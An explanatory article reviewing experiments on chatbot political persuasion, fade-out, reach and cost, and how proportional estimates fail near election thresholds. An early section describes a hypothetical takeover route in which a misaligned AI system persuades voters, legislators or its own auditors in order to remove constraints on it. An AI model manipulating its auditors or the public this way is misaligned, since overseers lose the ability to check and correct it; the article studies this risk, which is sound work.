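# Tipping points, social cascades and proportional effects in estimates of AI persuasion risk

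## What is measured in AI persuasion, and what is feared

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence systems, mostly chatbots built on large language models, to change what people believe or do. To study it, researchers have people talk with a chatbot instructed to argue for one side of a political question, and measure how far their opinions move compared with those of people who had no such conversation. The average difference, called the persuasion effect, has often exceeded ten points on a scale from 0 to 100 in recent experiments.

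People who assess the risks of advanced AI need a different quantity, the effect on a country or an institution if an AI system held such conversations with a great many people. In the worst case, persuasion could contribute to a takeover, in which a misaligned AI system (one that pursues goals its developers did not intend) gains power that humans can no longer take back. No experiment measures these effects, so an estimate has to start from the effect on one person and work upwards. The simplest method is multiplication, which assumes that twice as much persuasion does twice the harm. That is sometimes a fair approximation, but elections, protests and social conventions often do not respond in proportion to the amount of persuasion, and multiplication can then give an answer that is far too low or far too high.

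### Why opinion could matter to a takeover

An AI system that sought power would still depend on what people agree to or fail to prevent. Voters and legislators decide whether AI developers face binding rules, so shifting a vote on regulation could remove a constraint before it took effect. People in companies, ministries and armies can refuse an instruction, report a fault or switch a system off. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) raise the possibility that misaligned systems could use persuasion to influence consequential decisions, including the judgements of the people who audit them. The public can also protest, strike or demand that a government act, but it will not do so if it sees nothing to object to.

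These routes involve very different numbers of people. An audit team may have five members, a legislature several hundred and an electorate tens of millions. The routes also remain hypothetical. In the persuasion experiments, researchers told the AI what to argue for, so the results are evidence of how such a system could change opinions if it tried, not of whether any system would try.

### How a persuasion experiment works

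The design varies little from study to study. Researchers recruit participants, usually through an online platform that pays people to answer surveys. Each participant reads a statement of political opinion and rates their agreement from 0 to 100. Researchers then randomly assign participants to a treatment group, which talks with a chatbot instructed to argue for the statement, or to a control group, which does not. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again.

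The control group is necessary because people rarely give the same answer twice. They may think harder the second time, or guess what the researchers would like to hear. Suppose both groups start at an average of 50, and the treatment group ends at 62 and the control group at 51. The persuasion effect is 11 points, not 12, because one point of movement happened without any persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also gave the control group a chatbot conversation, on a neutral topic, so that simply chatting with an AI could not explain the difference. They also adjusted statistically for each person's initial rating, the issue, and the number of earlier conversations the person had had in the study.

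Researchers report these effects in percentage points. On a rating scale from 0 to 100, an effect of 10 points is a change in the average rating. It doesn't mean that 10% of people changed sides, because everyone may have moved 10 points, or one person in ten may have moved from 0 to 100 while the rest stayed put. With a yes-or-no outcome, such as signing a petition, an effect of 10 points means ten additional signatures for every hundred conversations. Votes and resignations are also yes-or-no outcomes, so estimating social consequences requires this second kind of figure, but most of the published evidence comes from rating scales.

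### How large the effects are

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers work mainly at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI. In the first two experiments, the AI systems moved agreement by about 13.9 points on average. Randomly chosen survey workers moved it by 4.7 points, professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm by 6.9, winners of a persuasion tournament by 7.2, and elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. The researchers then gave returning debaters about eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place. The coached debaters moved agreement by 9.7 points, an improvement too small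 to distinguish from chance.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did.

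Per conversation, the AI was between about one and a half and three times as persuasive as the various groups of humans, which is a real but not overwhelming advantage. The larger change may be in exposure, the number of people who receive a message or hold a conversation, because an AI system can hold a very large number of conversations at once, while a canvassing firm is limited by its number of canvassers.

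An earlier study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), shows more clearly how much the effect depends on the system. It tested 19 language models on 707 British political issues in more than 91,000 conversations. The average condition produced an effect of 9.4 points. For a system that combined the most persuasive model, prompt and training method, the researchers estimated an effect of 15.9 points overall and 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start. A tenfold increase in the computation used to train a model added about 1.6 points, whereas two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points because of later training alone. GPT-4o was also 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a fixed 200-word message.

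Both studies concerned policy issues, on which many people hold loose opinions. Preferences between well-known candidates are harder to move. Hause Lin and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 on experiments during three national election campaigns, in which chatbots argued for one of the two main candidates. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that in the United States a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. Gabriela Czarnek, one of Lin's co-authors, gave the second figure as 2.3 points in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*. Either effect is modest, though Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the effect of ordinary political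 advertising on vote choice below one percentage point.

Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the effect on opposition voters was much larger, at about 10 points. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reported a still larger effect among about 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. One plausible explanation for the difference is that American voters already knew a great deal about Trump and Harris, so the chatbot had little to add. The same article notes that people who knew less about politics were the easiest to persuade.

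The voter experiments also provide a rare count of how many people switched, in addition to shifts in scale points. David Rand, a senior author, told the news agency AFP that about one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland switched voting intention, and about one in 25 in the United States. He added that voting intentions are not votes, according to the AFP report carried by Free Malaysia Today.

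Published effects of AI persuasion range from about 2 to 26 points, depending on the question, the audience and the system. A risk estimate that applies the figure for an obscure policy issue to a presidential election will be wrong by a factor of several, even before any assumptions about society are added.

### How long the effects last

Much of the effect fades. In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again, 5 to 10 months after the conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The follow-up was not preregistered, but return rates did not differ between the AI and human groups, and the result held under several corrections for dropout.

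Studies with shorter follow-ups also found that effects faded. In the 19-model study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month, and Vargiu and Nai put the figure at about a third for the American voter experiment. The effect faded faster in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), where a five-minute chat raised Americans' warmth towards the other party by 9.75 points, or 0.46 standard deviations, but only about 0.15 standard deviations remained a week later. These studies measured different attitudes in different people, so they do not show a single rate of decay.

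How much decay matters depends on timing. A conversation on the eve of a vote would keep nearly all of its effect until the vote. A campaign to weaken public support for AI regulation over several years would lose most of each conversation's effect unless it kept returning to the same people. It is unclear whether repetition would maintain or increase the effect, because most experiments measure an immediate change after a single conversation. *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset that follows 770 Italians through four rounds of conversation, is one attempt to provide the evidence needed to answer this question.

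When a persuasive effect fades, it also doesn't undo actions people have already taken. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues let participants donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking with the AI raised the donated share by 21.3 percentage points, compared with 6.6 for professional canvassers. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation, but the charity kept the original money. A vote or the repeal of a law likewise stands after the effect that led to it fades.

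### Opinions and actions

A large effect on opinion does not necessarily imply a large effect on behaviour. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, tested this link with 14,779 British adults. AI systems tried to persuade them to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and electoral reform. The AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 in the second.

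The researchers then tested whether the versions of the AI that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures. In the first experiment, the correlation across 15 combinations of model and instruction was 0.05. In the second, it was 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies. Neither is distinguishable from zero, but with so few points the experiments could have missed a moderate correlation, so these figures alone would be weak evidence. It is more convincing that instructions to supply facts about the issue were among the best of the eight strategies at changing opinions and the worst at producing signatures, although even they increased signing by 16.2 percentage points.

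Opinions changed mainly among participants who had not supported the petition, while signatures came mainly from those who already supported it. In the takeover routes described above, an AI system could therefore, in principle, mobilise an existing minority without moving average opinion much, and an opinion poll would then show little. It could also soften the views of many opponents who never act on the change. A risk estimate that converts attitude points directly into votes or protests relies on a link that Hackenburg and colleagues looked for in the petition experiments and did not find.

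But signing a petition takes little effort. Nobody has shown that a ten-minute conversation would lead an official to break a rule or a voter to abandon their party in an election.

### Who would be exposed

All these effects are averages among people who agreed to talk and were paid for it. In the comparison with human persuaders, conversations on policy issues lasted a median of 14 minutes, and a political campaign would struggle to get that much time from strangers. Rand also points out, in Waldron's account, that a chatbot persuades only people who engage with it. Participants in the voter experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release on the study.

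An AI can be less persuasive when people know it intends to persuade them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment on 60 British policy positions on which AI had earlier proved persuasive, with effects of 10.1 to 21.3 points. Disclosing the AI's persuasive intent lowered persuasion on all 60, by at least 2 points according to the issue-level estimates, but a misaligned system would have no reason to disclose its intent.

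General-purpose assistants present a different problem because people already seek them out. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk with chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found that voice conversations with an AI shifted opinions even when the AI was not instructed to persuade. Exposure may therefore be very small for a campaign's chatbot but very large for an assistant that people use daily, and this difference could easily outweigh any difference in persuasiveness.

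### From persuaded people to social outcomes

Even if we knew the persuasion effect, its decay and the exposure exactly, we could calculate only how many people were persuaded. Estimating harm also requires the response curve, which relates how many people an AI system persuades, or how far it persuades them, to the size or probability of the social outcome.

The curve relating the number of people persuaded to the size of the effect can take four basic shapes. It is straight when each person adds the same amount, as with small donations to a lobby group. It steepens when later recruits add more than earlier ones, for instance because a larger crowd makes a protest safer to join. It flattens when the most useful people are persuaded first, or when further persuasion reaches people who would have acted anyway. It is a step when there is no effect until the number crosses a fixed threshold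 and the full effect occurs at once, as in the standard case of winning an election.

Suppose the harm is the repeal of an AI safety law. The table gives invented probabilities of repeal for three sizes of campaign.

| Response curve | 10,000 persuaded | 20,000 persuaded | 40,000 persuaded |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Straight | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| Steepening | 1% | 4% | 16% |
| Flattening | 1% | 1.4% | 2% |
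| Step, with the line at 30,000 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A proportional estimate assumes that the curve is straight. An analyst who knew only that 10,000 persuaded people meant a 1% chance of repeal would predict a 4% chance for 40,000. The true chance is four times as high as predicted if the curve steepens, and half as high if it flattens. The error is worse if the curve is a step. An analyst who observed only the small campaign would see no effect and predict none for the large one, while one who observed only the large campaign would give the small one a 25% chance of success, although it had none.

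Real curves can combine these shapes, and reactions such as backlash and counter-campaigns can change them further. Persuasion can also fade, and the effect depends on how many people are still persuaded when the decision is made. A campaign that persuaded 40,000 people in January may have far fewer than 30,000 still persuaded by the autumn.

Discussions of AI persuasion often treat several ideas about sudden change as the same. A tipping point is a threshold past which a small further change moves a group to a very different stable state. If enough employees refuse an order, for example, refusal may become normal and remain so. A cascade is a chain in which each person's act makes the next person's act more likely. It can move a group past a tipping point, but it can also stop after a few people.

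A step outcome can occur without a cascade. In a referendum with a margin of 30,000 votes, the voters whom an AI system persuades may have no contact with one another, because the counting rule alone produces the jump. A risk estimate for such a vote depends mainly on how close it would otherwise have been, while an estimate for a cascade depends mainly on how people respond to one another. The persuasion experiments provide almost no information about those responses, because they assign strangers to separate conversations and measure each person's answer alone.

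## The proportional estimate

A proportional estimate ignores how people respond to one another. It takes the effect on one person and multiplies:

number persuaded = people reached × persuasion effect × share that lasts × discount

The discount accounts for the difference between an experiment and everyday life, where people pay less attention to a message and hear others that contradict it. It is the fraction of the laboratory effect that remains, so a discount of 14% leaves 14% of the effect. Suppose a campaign reaches one million people with an effect of 10 percentage points on a yes-or-no question, 40% of the effect lasts until the decision, and the discount is 14%. The campaign then persuades 1,000,000 × 0.10 × 0.40 × 0.14 = 5,600 people. To estimate the total harm, an analyst multiplies this number by the harm that each persuaded person adds.

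Errors multiply as well, so if all four numbers are twice as high as they should be, the result is 16 times too high. But the method's main attraction is that anyone who doubts one of the numbers can replace it and see how the result changes.

### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) made such an estimate with real prices in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They asked whether a chatbot could persuade American voters more cheaply than the video advertisements campaigns already buy. They took the persuasion effect from two experiments with 10,417 participants.

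The first experiment, in December 2024, was about whether immigrants without legal status should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Some participants watched a three-minute video in which a teacher explained why he supported the policy. Others discussed the policy with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a control group watched an unrelated video. The teacher's video and the chatbot each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and five weeks later the effect of each was about 5 points. Whether the chatbot introduced itself as a human or an AI made no detectable difference.

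The second experiment used a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and replaced the teacher with campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. It added two issues, transgender people's use of public restrooms and the minimum wage. The chatbot and the advertisements again won over about the same share of people, although the advertisements moved average ratings slightly further. This experiment had no follow-up, so the 5-point lasting effect was measured on only one issue, and the video used in that test was several times as long as a normal advertisement.

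Chen and colleagues then estimated the cost of reaching people. Campaign practitioners told them that a thousand showings of an unskippable YouTube ad cost about $50 in the 2024 election, or 5 cents each. The researchers assumed that 1% of the 5-point effect would remain outside the experiment. That leaves 0.05 points, or one persuaded voter for every 2,000 showings, at a cost of $100.

For the chatbot, the researchers tried recruiting people themselves. They spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements inviting people to chat and got 55 conversations, at $3.68 each including 5 cents for running the model. Offering people $1 to take part reduced the cost per conversation to $2.64. On Prolific, a platform that pays people to answer surveys, a conversation cost about $2.39. Here the researchers assumed that none of the 5-point effect would be lost, so one conversation in 20 would persuade someone.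 The cost per persuaded voter was then $74 with the advertisements alone, $53 with the $1 offer and $48 on Prolific.

The video was easier to scale than the chatbot. By YouTube's estimate, a month-long campaign would reach 42 million viewers, which would persuade 21,000 voters even at the 1% discount. Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough to produce 5,500 persuaded voters. The Meta advertisement that offered payment reached 8,253 people, of whom 73 wrote at least two statements to the chatbot. At that rate, showing it to 130 million adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 persuaded voters. Whether 57,000 votes would matter depends on how close the election is. Chen and colleagues add that the 57,000 figure may be an upper limit, because people respond more readily to a university than to other advertisers.

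The Meta figures are slightly inconsistent. The $53 cost is based on every conversation in which the person made at least one statement, while the figure of 57,000 voters is based only on conversations with at least two. Counting only the longer conversations raises the cost to about $74 per persuaded voter.

### One discount or two

The chatbot appears cheaper than video, at $48 to $74 compared with $100, only because the estimates apply different discounts, 1% for the video and 100% for the chatbot. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, a news report on the study's publication in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*, gives similar figures without mentioning the discounts.

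Chen and colleagues took the 1% from a survey that asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a YouTube advertisement's effect would remain in real life. The question did not cover chatbots. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The researchers chose the lowest because field studies have often found minimal effects and experts tend to be overconfident in judging what persuades people.

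The table repeats the study's calculation with the same discount for both methods. The $100 for video and the chatbot costs at 100% come from the study, and the other figures are recalculated from its prices.

| Share of the laboratory effect that remains | Video | Chatbot, recruited on Prolific | Chatbot, recruited by unpaid Meta advertisement |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | $1 | $48 | $74 |
| 14% | $7 | $341 | $526 |
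| 1% | $100 | $4,780 | $7,360 |

With a common discount, the Prolific chatbot costs about 48 times as much as the video in every row. The discount cancels out and the two were about equally persuasive, so the ratio reflects their prices of $2.39 per conversation and 5 cents per showing. Even if the chatbot kept its full effect, it would be cheaper than the video only if the video kept less than about 2% of its own. If the median expert is right about video, the chatbot would be more expensive at any discount.

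Applying the same discount to the chatbot as to the video probably reduces the chatbot's effect too much, though. Part of the video's discount reflects inattention, and a person typing replies has to pay more attention than someone waiting for an advertisement to end. A campaign that recruited on Prolific would also come close to repeating the original experiment. But both methods need some discount because voters go on to hear opposing arguments and may agree with a policy without changing their vote. Chen and colleagues also found from transcripts that Prolific participants engaged more readily than those recruited through Meta, which makes it especially hard to defend keeping 100% of the effect for the Meta figures. The share to keep for a chatbot is likely between the video's share and 100%, but the study has no field measurement to narrow this range.

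Chen and colleagues present the calculation as a way to set bounds and acknowledge that the two discounts differ. They conclude that chatbots did not yet pose a substantially greater threat than existing campaign methods. A lower discount for the chatbot would strengthen that conclusion but undermine the claim that chatbots are cheaper.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that newer chatbots raised support for the immigration policy by 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. On the minimum wage, chatbots raised support by 13.6 points, compared with 5.9 for an advertisement from the earlier study, after adjustment for differences between the samples. If those advantages lasted, the cost gap under a common discount would fall from 48 times to about 32 times for immigration and 21 times for the minimum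 wage. The researchers measured only immediate effects, so it is not clear that the advantages would last.

### Why reach usually matters more than persuasiveness

A more persuasive chatbot still persuades fewer people than cheap video for the same money in this calculation, because the price of reaching people varies much more than the effect on each person. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* makes the general argument that widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but highly persuasive messages are rarely tens or hundreds of times as persuasive as average ones. Suppose one message is three times as persuasive as usual and another reaches 100 times as many people as usual. If they are otherwise typical, the second persuades about 33 times as many people as the first.

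Chen and colleagues' figures fit this pattern. The potential audience was about 380 times as large on YouTube as on Prolific, while the chatbot and the video had nearly the same effect on each person. Running the model cost only 5 cents of the $2.39 spent on each conversation, about 2%. The rest went on getting someone to take part, so cheaper AI would save a campaign very little. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) similarly predicts that, even with widespread use of AI, most people will still consume little political news and lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to achieve at scale.

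This reasoning is less reassuring about general-purpose assistants, which people already seek out. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that six leading chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025. If each user had one conversation with the 5-point lasting effect, the systems would persuade about 6 million people with no discount, 850,000 if 14% of that number remained after discounting, and 60,000 if 1% remained. These figures are illustrative, and the range is wide because the experiments did not test an assistant that users already trust and that brings up politics unprompted. Chen and colleagues think it very likely that chatbots will become more persuasive as users come to trust them.

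The argument also applies only where reach can vary. An audit team of five provides an audience of at most five, so the outcome depends on how persuasive the system is and whom it persuades.

### What the multiplication takes for granted

Even if its numbers are right, the estimate depends on five assumptions, each of which holds in some circumstances: effects add up, people do not influence one another, each person counts equally, nobody mounts a response to the campaign, and harm is proportional to the number of people persuaded.

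Adding up effects is safest when each person has a single conversation. It is much less certain that ten conversations with one person have ten times the effect of one. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, tried to test this with news articles about legalising marijuana, which participants read in one or both of two survey rounds about a week apart. The experiment began with 7,393 people, but the researchers concluded that they would need an unrealistically large sample to detect whether a second article added to the effect of the first. In earlier experiments that they review, a second exposure added less than the first or nothing at all. Data on real audiences do link repeated exposure to partisan news with changes in attitudes and votes, but people choose their own news, so it is hard to separate its effect from their reasons for choosing it. Multiplying the effect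 of one conversation by the number of conversations per person probably overestimates the total effect.

An AI conversation may also replace other persuasion. If someone talks with a chatbot instead of watching a campaign advertisement that would have moved them equally far in the same direction, the net change is zero. Hackenburg and colleagues list this displacement among the things researchers still need to measure before they can use the effect per conversation to estimate the effect on society.

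It is reasonable to ignore influence between people when the persuaded are scattered strangers who decide in private, as in a secret ballot. Even when people do influence each other, the total effect can still be proportional to the amount of persuasion. Suppose each persuaded person persuades another 0.2 people on average, each of whom persuades another 0.2, and so on. The total effect is then 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + …, or 1.25, times the direct effect, a ratio called the social multiplier. An estimate that left it out would be 20% too low, but twice as much persuasion would still have twice the effect. Proportionality fails when people become easier or harder to influence as the number already persuaded grows.

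Votes count equally within a constituency, but persuading someone does not necessarily change their vote. Chen and colleagues' "persuaded voter" is someone who came to agree with a policy, and who may still vote as before. The estimate also depends on which action it counts. In the second petition experiment described above, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI raised the share of people who directed charity earnings to the organisation behind the petition by only 6.1 percentage points, less than a third of its effect on signing. Some people also have much more power than others. An engineer who can switch off an AI system matters more to a takeover than thousands of people who have no access to it. Counting everyone equally can still give the right average if the system persuades powerful and powerless people at the same rate, but not if it targets the people who matter most.

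The premise that nobody responds is plausible for a campaign too small or too well hidden to attract attention. A large campaign would change the conditions it operates in. Chen and colleagues note that advertising prices tend to rise before major elections as campaigns compete for space, so the millionth conversation may cost more than the first. Opponents can use chatbots too, and platforms can tighten identity checks. People might also learn to dismiss arguments that come from AI, although Hackenburg and colleagues point out that studies have not so far found that labelling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive. Most of these responses would make a proportional estimate too high.

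Some harms are proportional to the number of people persuaded, such as the money that a dishonest fundraiser collects in small donations. For other harms, the best defence of proportionality is that almost any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough distance. In the steepening example from the previous section, the probability of repeal was 4% with 20,000 people persuaded and 16% with 40,000. On that curve, persuading another 1,000 people beyond the first 20,000 would raise the probability by 0.41 percentage points, and a straight line with the curve's slope at 20,000 predicts a rise of 0.40. For 40,000 people, the same line predicts a probability of only 12%, compared with 16% on the curve.

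The slope has to be measured near current conditions. Dividing 4% by 20,000 people would predict an increase of 0.20 points from the next 1,000, about half the true figure. With the right slope, a proportional estimate is a sound first approximation for small shifts far from any tipping point. Near a tipping point, it can be badly wrong even for a small shift, although averaging over the possible locations of an unknown threshold can sometimes justify a proportional estimate.

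## Close elections

An election's result changes only when the vote margin crosses a threshold, so the chance that a given amount of persuasion changes the winner depends on how close the race would otherwise have been. If voters do not influence one another, a forecast of the margin and its uncertainty is enough to calculate that chance.

### The margin calculation

Let the margin be candidate A's percentage of the vote minus candidate B's. Suppose an AI system persuades enough people to vote for A to raise the margin by *s* points. This changes the winner only if A would otherwise have lost by less than *s* points. Nobody knows the margin in advance, so the persuasion raises A's chance of winning by the probability that the margin would otherwise have fallen between −*s* and 0.

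A voter who switches from B to A moves the margin by two votes, because B loses one and A gains one, while a new voter for A moves it by one. If a million people vote and B leads by one point, or 10,000 votes, A needs 5,001 switchers or 10,001 new voters to win. An AI system that switched 1% of voters from B to A would shift the margin by 2 points, so an analyst who confused the share of voters switched with the change in the margin would be wrong by a factor of two.

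The calculation also needs a probability for each possible margin. Suppose the margin follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on the forecast *m*, with a standard deviation of 4 points. The result then falls within 4 points of the forecast about 68% of the time. If Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, then

added chance of winning = Φ((m + s)/4) − Φ(m/4)

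In an even race, a 1-point shift toward A adds Φ(0.25) − Φ(0), or 9.9 percentage points, to A's chance of winning. If A is forecast to lose by 8 points, the same shift adds Φ(−1.75) − Φ(−2), or 1.7 percentage points. The table compares the effects of larger shifts with proportional estimates, which multiply the effect of the first point by the size of the shift.

| Shift in the margin | Even race: true gain | Even race: proportional estimate | A behind by 8: true gain | A behind by 8: proportional estimate |
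|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 point | 9.9 | 9.9 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 2 points | 19.1 | 19.7 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| 4 points | 34.1 | 39.5 | 13.6 | 6.9 |
| 8 points | 47.7 | 79.0 | 47.7 | 13.8 |

In the even race, the proportional estimate is that an 8-point shift raises A's chance of winning by 79 percentage points, although it could rise by at most 50. For the candidate who is 8 points behind, the estimate is too low by a factor of more than three. These errors arise because the first point of persuasion adds the most to the chance of winning in an even race, whereas for a trailing candidate each point adds more than the one before until the race is even.

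The estimates also depend on the standard deviation of the forecast error. If it were 2 points, a 1-point shift would add 19.1 percentage points to the chance of winning in the even race, but only about 0.02 for the candidate who is 8 points behind. A more accurate forecast therefore makes the estimated effect of persuasion larger in close races and nearly zero in the rest.

In the American voter experiment described earlier, about one respondent in 25 switched voting intention. If every voter had such a conversation, and every switch favoured the same candidate and lasted until the vote, the margin would move by 8 points. If one voter in ten had one, the margin would move by 0.8 points, which would raise that candidate's chance of winning an even race by 7.9 percentage points.

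### Margins in real elections

Florida decided the 2000 US presidential election, and George W. Bush won the state by 537 votes out of nearly six million. In 2016 Donald Trump won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania by a combined 77,744 votes, according to the Federal Election Commission's *Official 2016 Presidential General Election Results* (2017), while losing the national vote by 2.9 million. Winning those three states would have given Hillary Clinton a majority of the electoral votes and the presidency.

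Joe Biden won the national popular vote in 2020 by 7.1 million votes, according to GameTimePA's *2020 Presidential Election Results & Electoral Map* (2020). But he won Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin by a combined 42,918 votes, and losing all three would have left a tie in electoral votes. His margin in Pennsylvania was larger, at 80,555 votes, according to the state's official returns in Pennsylvania Elections' *2020 Presidential Election*.

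The table compares these margins with Chen and colleagues' estimate of 57,000 voters persuaded by a chatbot campaign, under the generous assumption that each of them switches candidates. The last column divides the 57,000 among the states by their share of that year's national vote.

| Deciding state | Margin in votes | Switchers needed | Share of the 57,000, spread nationally |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
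| Florida 2000 | 537 | 269 | about 3,200 |
| Michigan 2016 | 10,704 | 5,353 | about 2,000 |
| Wisconsin 2016 | 22,748 | 11,375 | about 1,200 |
| Pennsylvania 2016 | 44,292 | 22,147 | about 2,600 |
| Arizona 2020 | 10,457 | 5,229 | about 1,200 |
| Georgia 2020 | 11,779 | 5,890 | about 1,800 |
| Wisconsin 2020 | 20,682 | 10,342 | about 1,200 |

A campaign spread nationally would have produced about twelve times the switchers needed to reverse the result in Florida, but too few to reverse any of the other states. Its 57,000 switchers would have been enough to change all three elections if they had been concentrated in the deciding states. The three deciding states of 2016 needed 38,875 switchers in total, and those of 2020 needed 21,461.

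However, concentrating persuaded voters in a few close states is harder than this comparison suggests. The figure of 57,000 already assumes that about half of all American adults see the campaign's Meta advertisement. The three deciding states of 2016 cast about 10% of the national vote, so at the same response rate, about 5,800 of the persuaded voters would live there. Showing the advertisement to every adult in those states would only double that number. The campaign could probably afford to persuade 38,875 voters, which at $74 each would cost less than $3 million, but it would run out of people willing to talk to its chatbot. It would also have to know in advance which states would be close.

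### How many votes campaigns move

Field experiments suggest smaller persuasive effects than survey experiments do. In a field experiment, researchers randomly choose which real voters a campaign contacts and compare them with voters it left alone. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined the results of 40 such experiments and found an average effect of zero on which candidate Americans chose. Their nine new experiments, which increased the evidence on personal contact tenfold, also found an average effect of zero.

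Kalla and Broockman found that campaign contact persuaded voters in two rare circumstances. The first was when campaigns contacted voters long before election day and researchers measured the effect immediately, though it later decayed. The second was when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the opposing campaign invested heavily in finding persuadable voters. Working America, the organisation that ran the nine new experiments, found such voters by testing its message early and then concentrating on the kinds of people who had responded. In one state, this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting by polls and intuition, according to Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *What campaigns need to know about the difficulty of persuading*. At that rate, and if enough such voters existed, covering Trump's 2016 margin in Michigan would have taken about 96,000 conversations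 if each extra vote was a switch from Trump, or about 191,000 if each came from a new voter.

The experiments tested human canvassers and conventional campaign material, so they don't directly measure what a chatbot can do. But they show that a message can lose nearly all its effect between a survey and a general election, where voters know the candidates' parties and hear from both sides. A chatbot that made 4% of the electorate switch would be an extraordinary exception to these results.

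A much smaller effect could go undetected and still decide an election. In Michigan in 2016, switching 0.11% of voters would have changed the result. A simple experiment would need about four million voters in each group to reliably detect a change of 0.1 percentage points in a candidate's vote share, although good data on past voting would reduce that number. An average of zero across 49 experiments is therefore strong evidence against large effects but weak evidence against effects this small. In the even race above, switching 0.1% of voters would raise a candidate's chance of winning by about 2 percentage points.

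### AI in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns used AI to hold text conversations with voters before the November 2026 midterm elections. A partner at Vector Political, a Democratic consulting firm, told CBS News (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*) that the firm had sent over 3 million messages and got more than 35,000 conversations, a response rate of about 1.2%. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for the House in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts, and about 400 people had a back-and-forth exchange. Vector Political also said that 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed in the conversation for at least an hour, so the few people who engage may do so more deeply than participants in most experiments.

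Even if one in 25 of the firm's conversations had switched a vote, the rate found in the survey experiment, the total would have been 1,400 votes across all its clients' races. That could decide one very close contest, but not many at once.

Using AI may also hurt campaigns. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) described campaign contact to 1,800 people each in the United States and Britain, varying whether it came from a human or a chatbot and whether it aimed to inform or persuade. People rated contact from AI as less acceptable and more threatening to their autonomy, and they trusted the organisation behind it less. The researchers infer that such reactions would limit people's exposure to AI outreach, but willingness to take part was the only one of their six outcomes that was not consistently worse for AI. Participants also judged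 only a description of the contact, and their ratings may not predict whether they would answer a text.

General-purpose assistants reached far more people. Estimates of how many American adults used AI for election information range from 8% to 40%, depending on the survey's wording, according to *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), an audit by Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). If 8% of Michigan's voters had consulted an assistant in 2016, it would have had to change the votes of 1.4% of them, all in the same direction, to reverse the result. In Pennsylvania, the figure would have been 4.5%.

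The Princeton researchers had 160 people in five states with competitive Senate races ask ChatGPT the same questions from their own accounts in the last four days of the campaign. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a candidate outright. When ChatGPT could draw on its memory of earlier conversations, its answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. A week after the vote, the researchers repeated the test, asking whom people should have voted for. CITP's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) reports that 34 of 616 answers named a better match, usually a Democrat.

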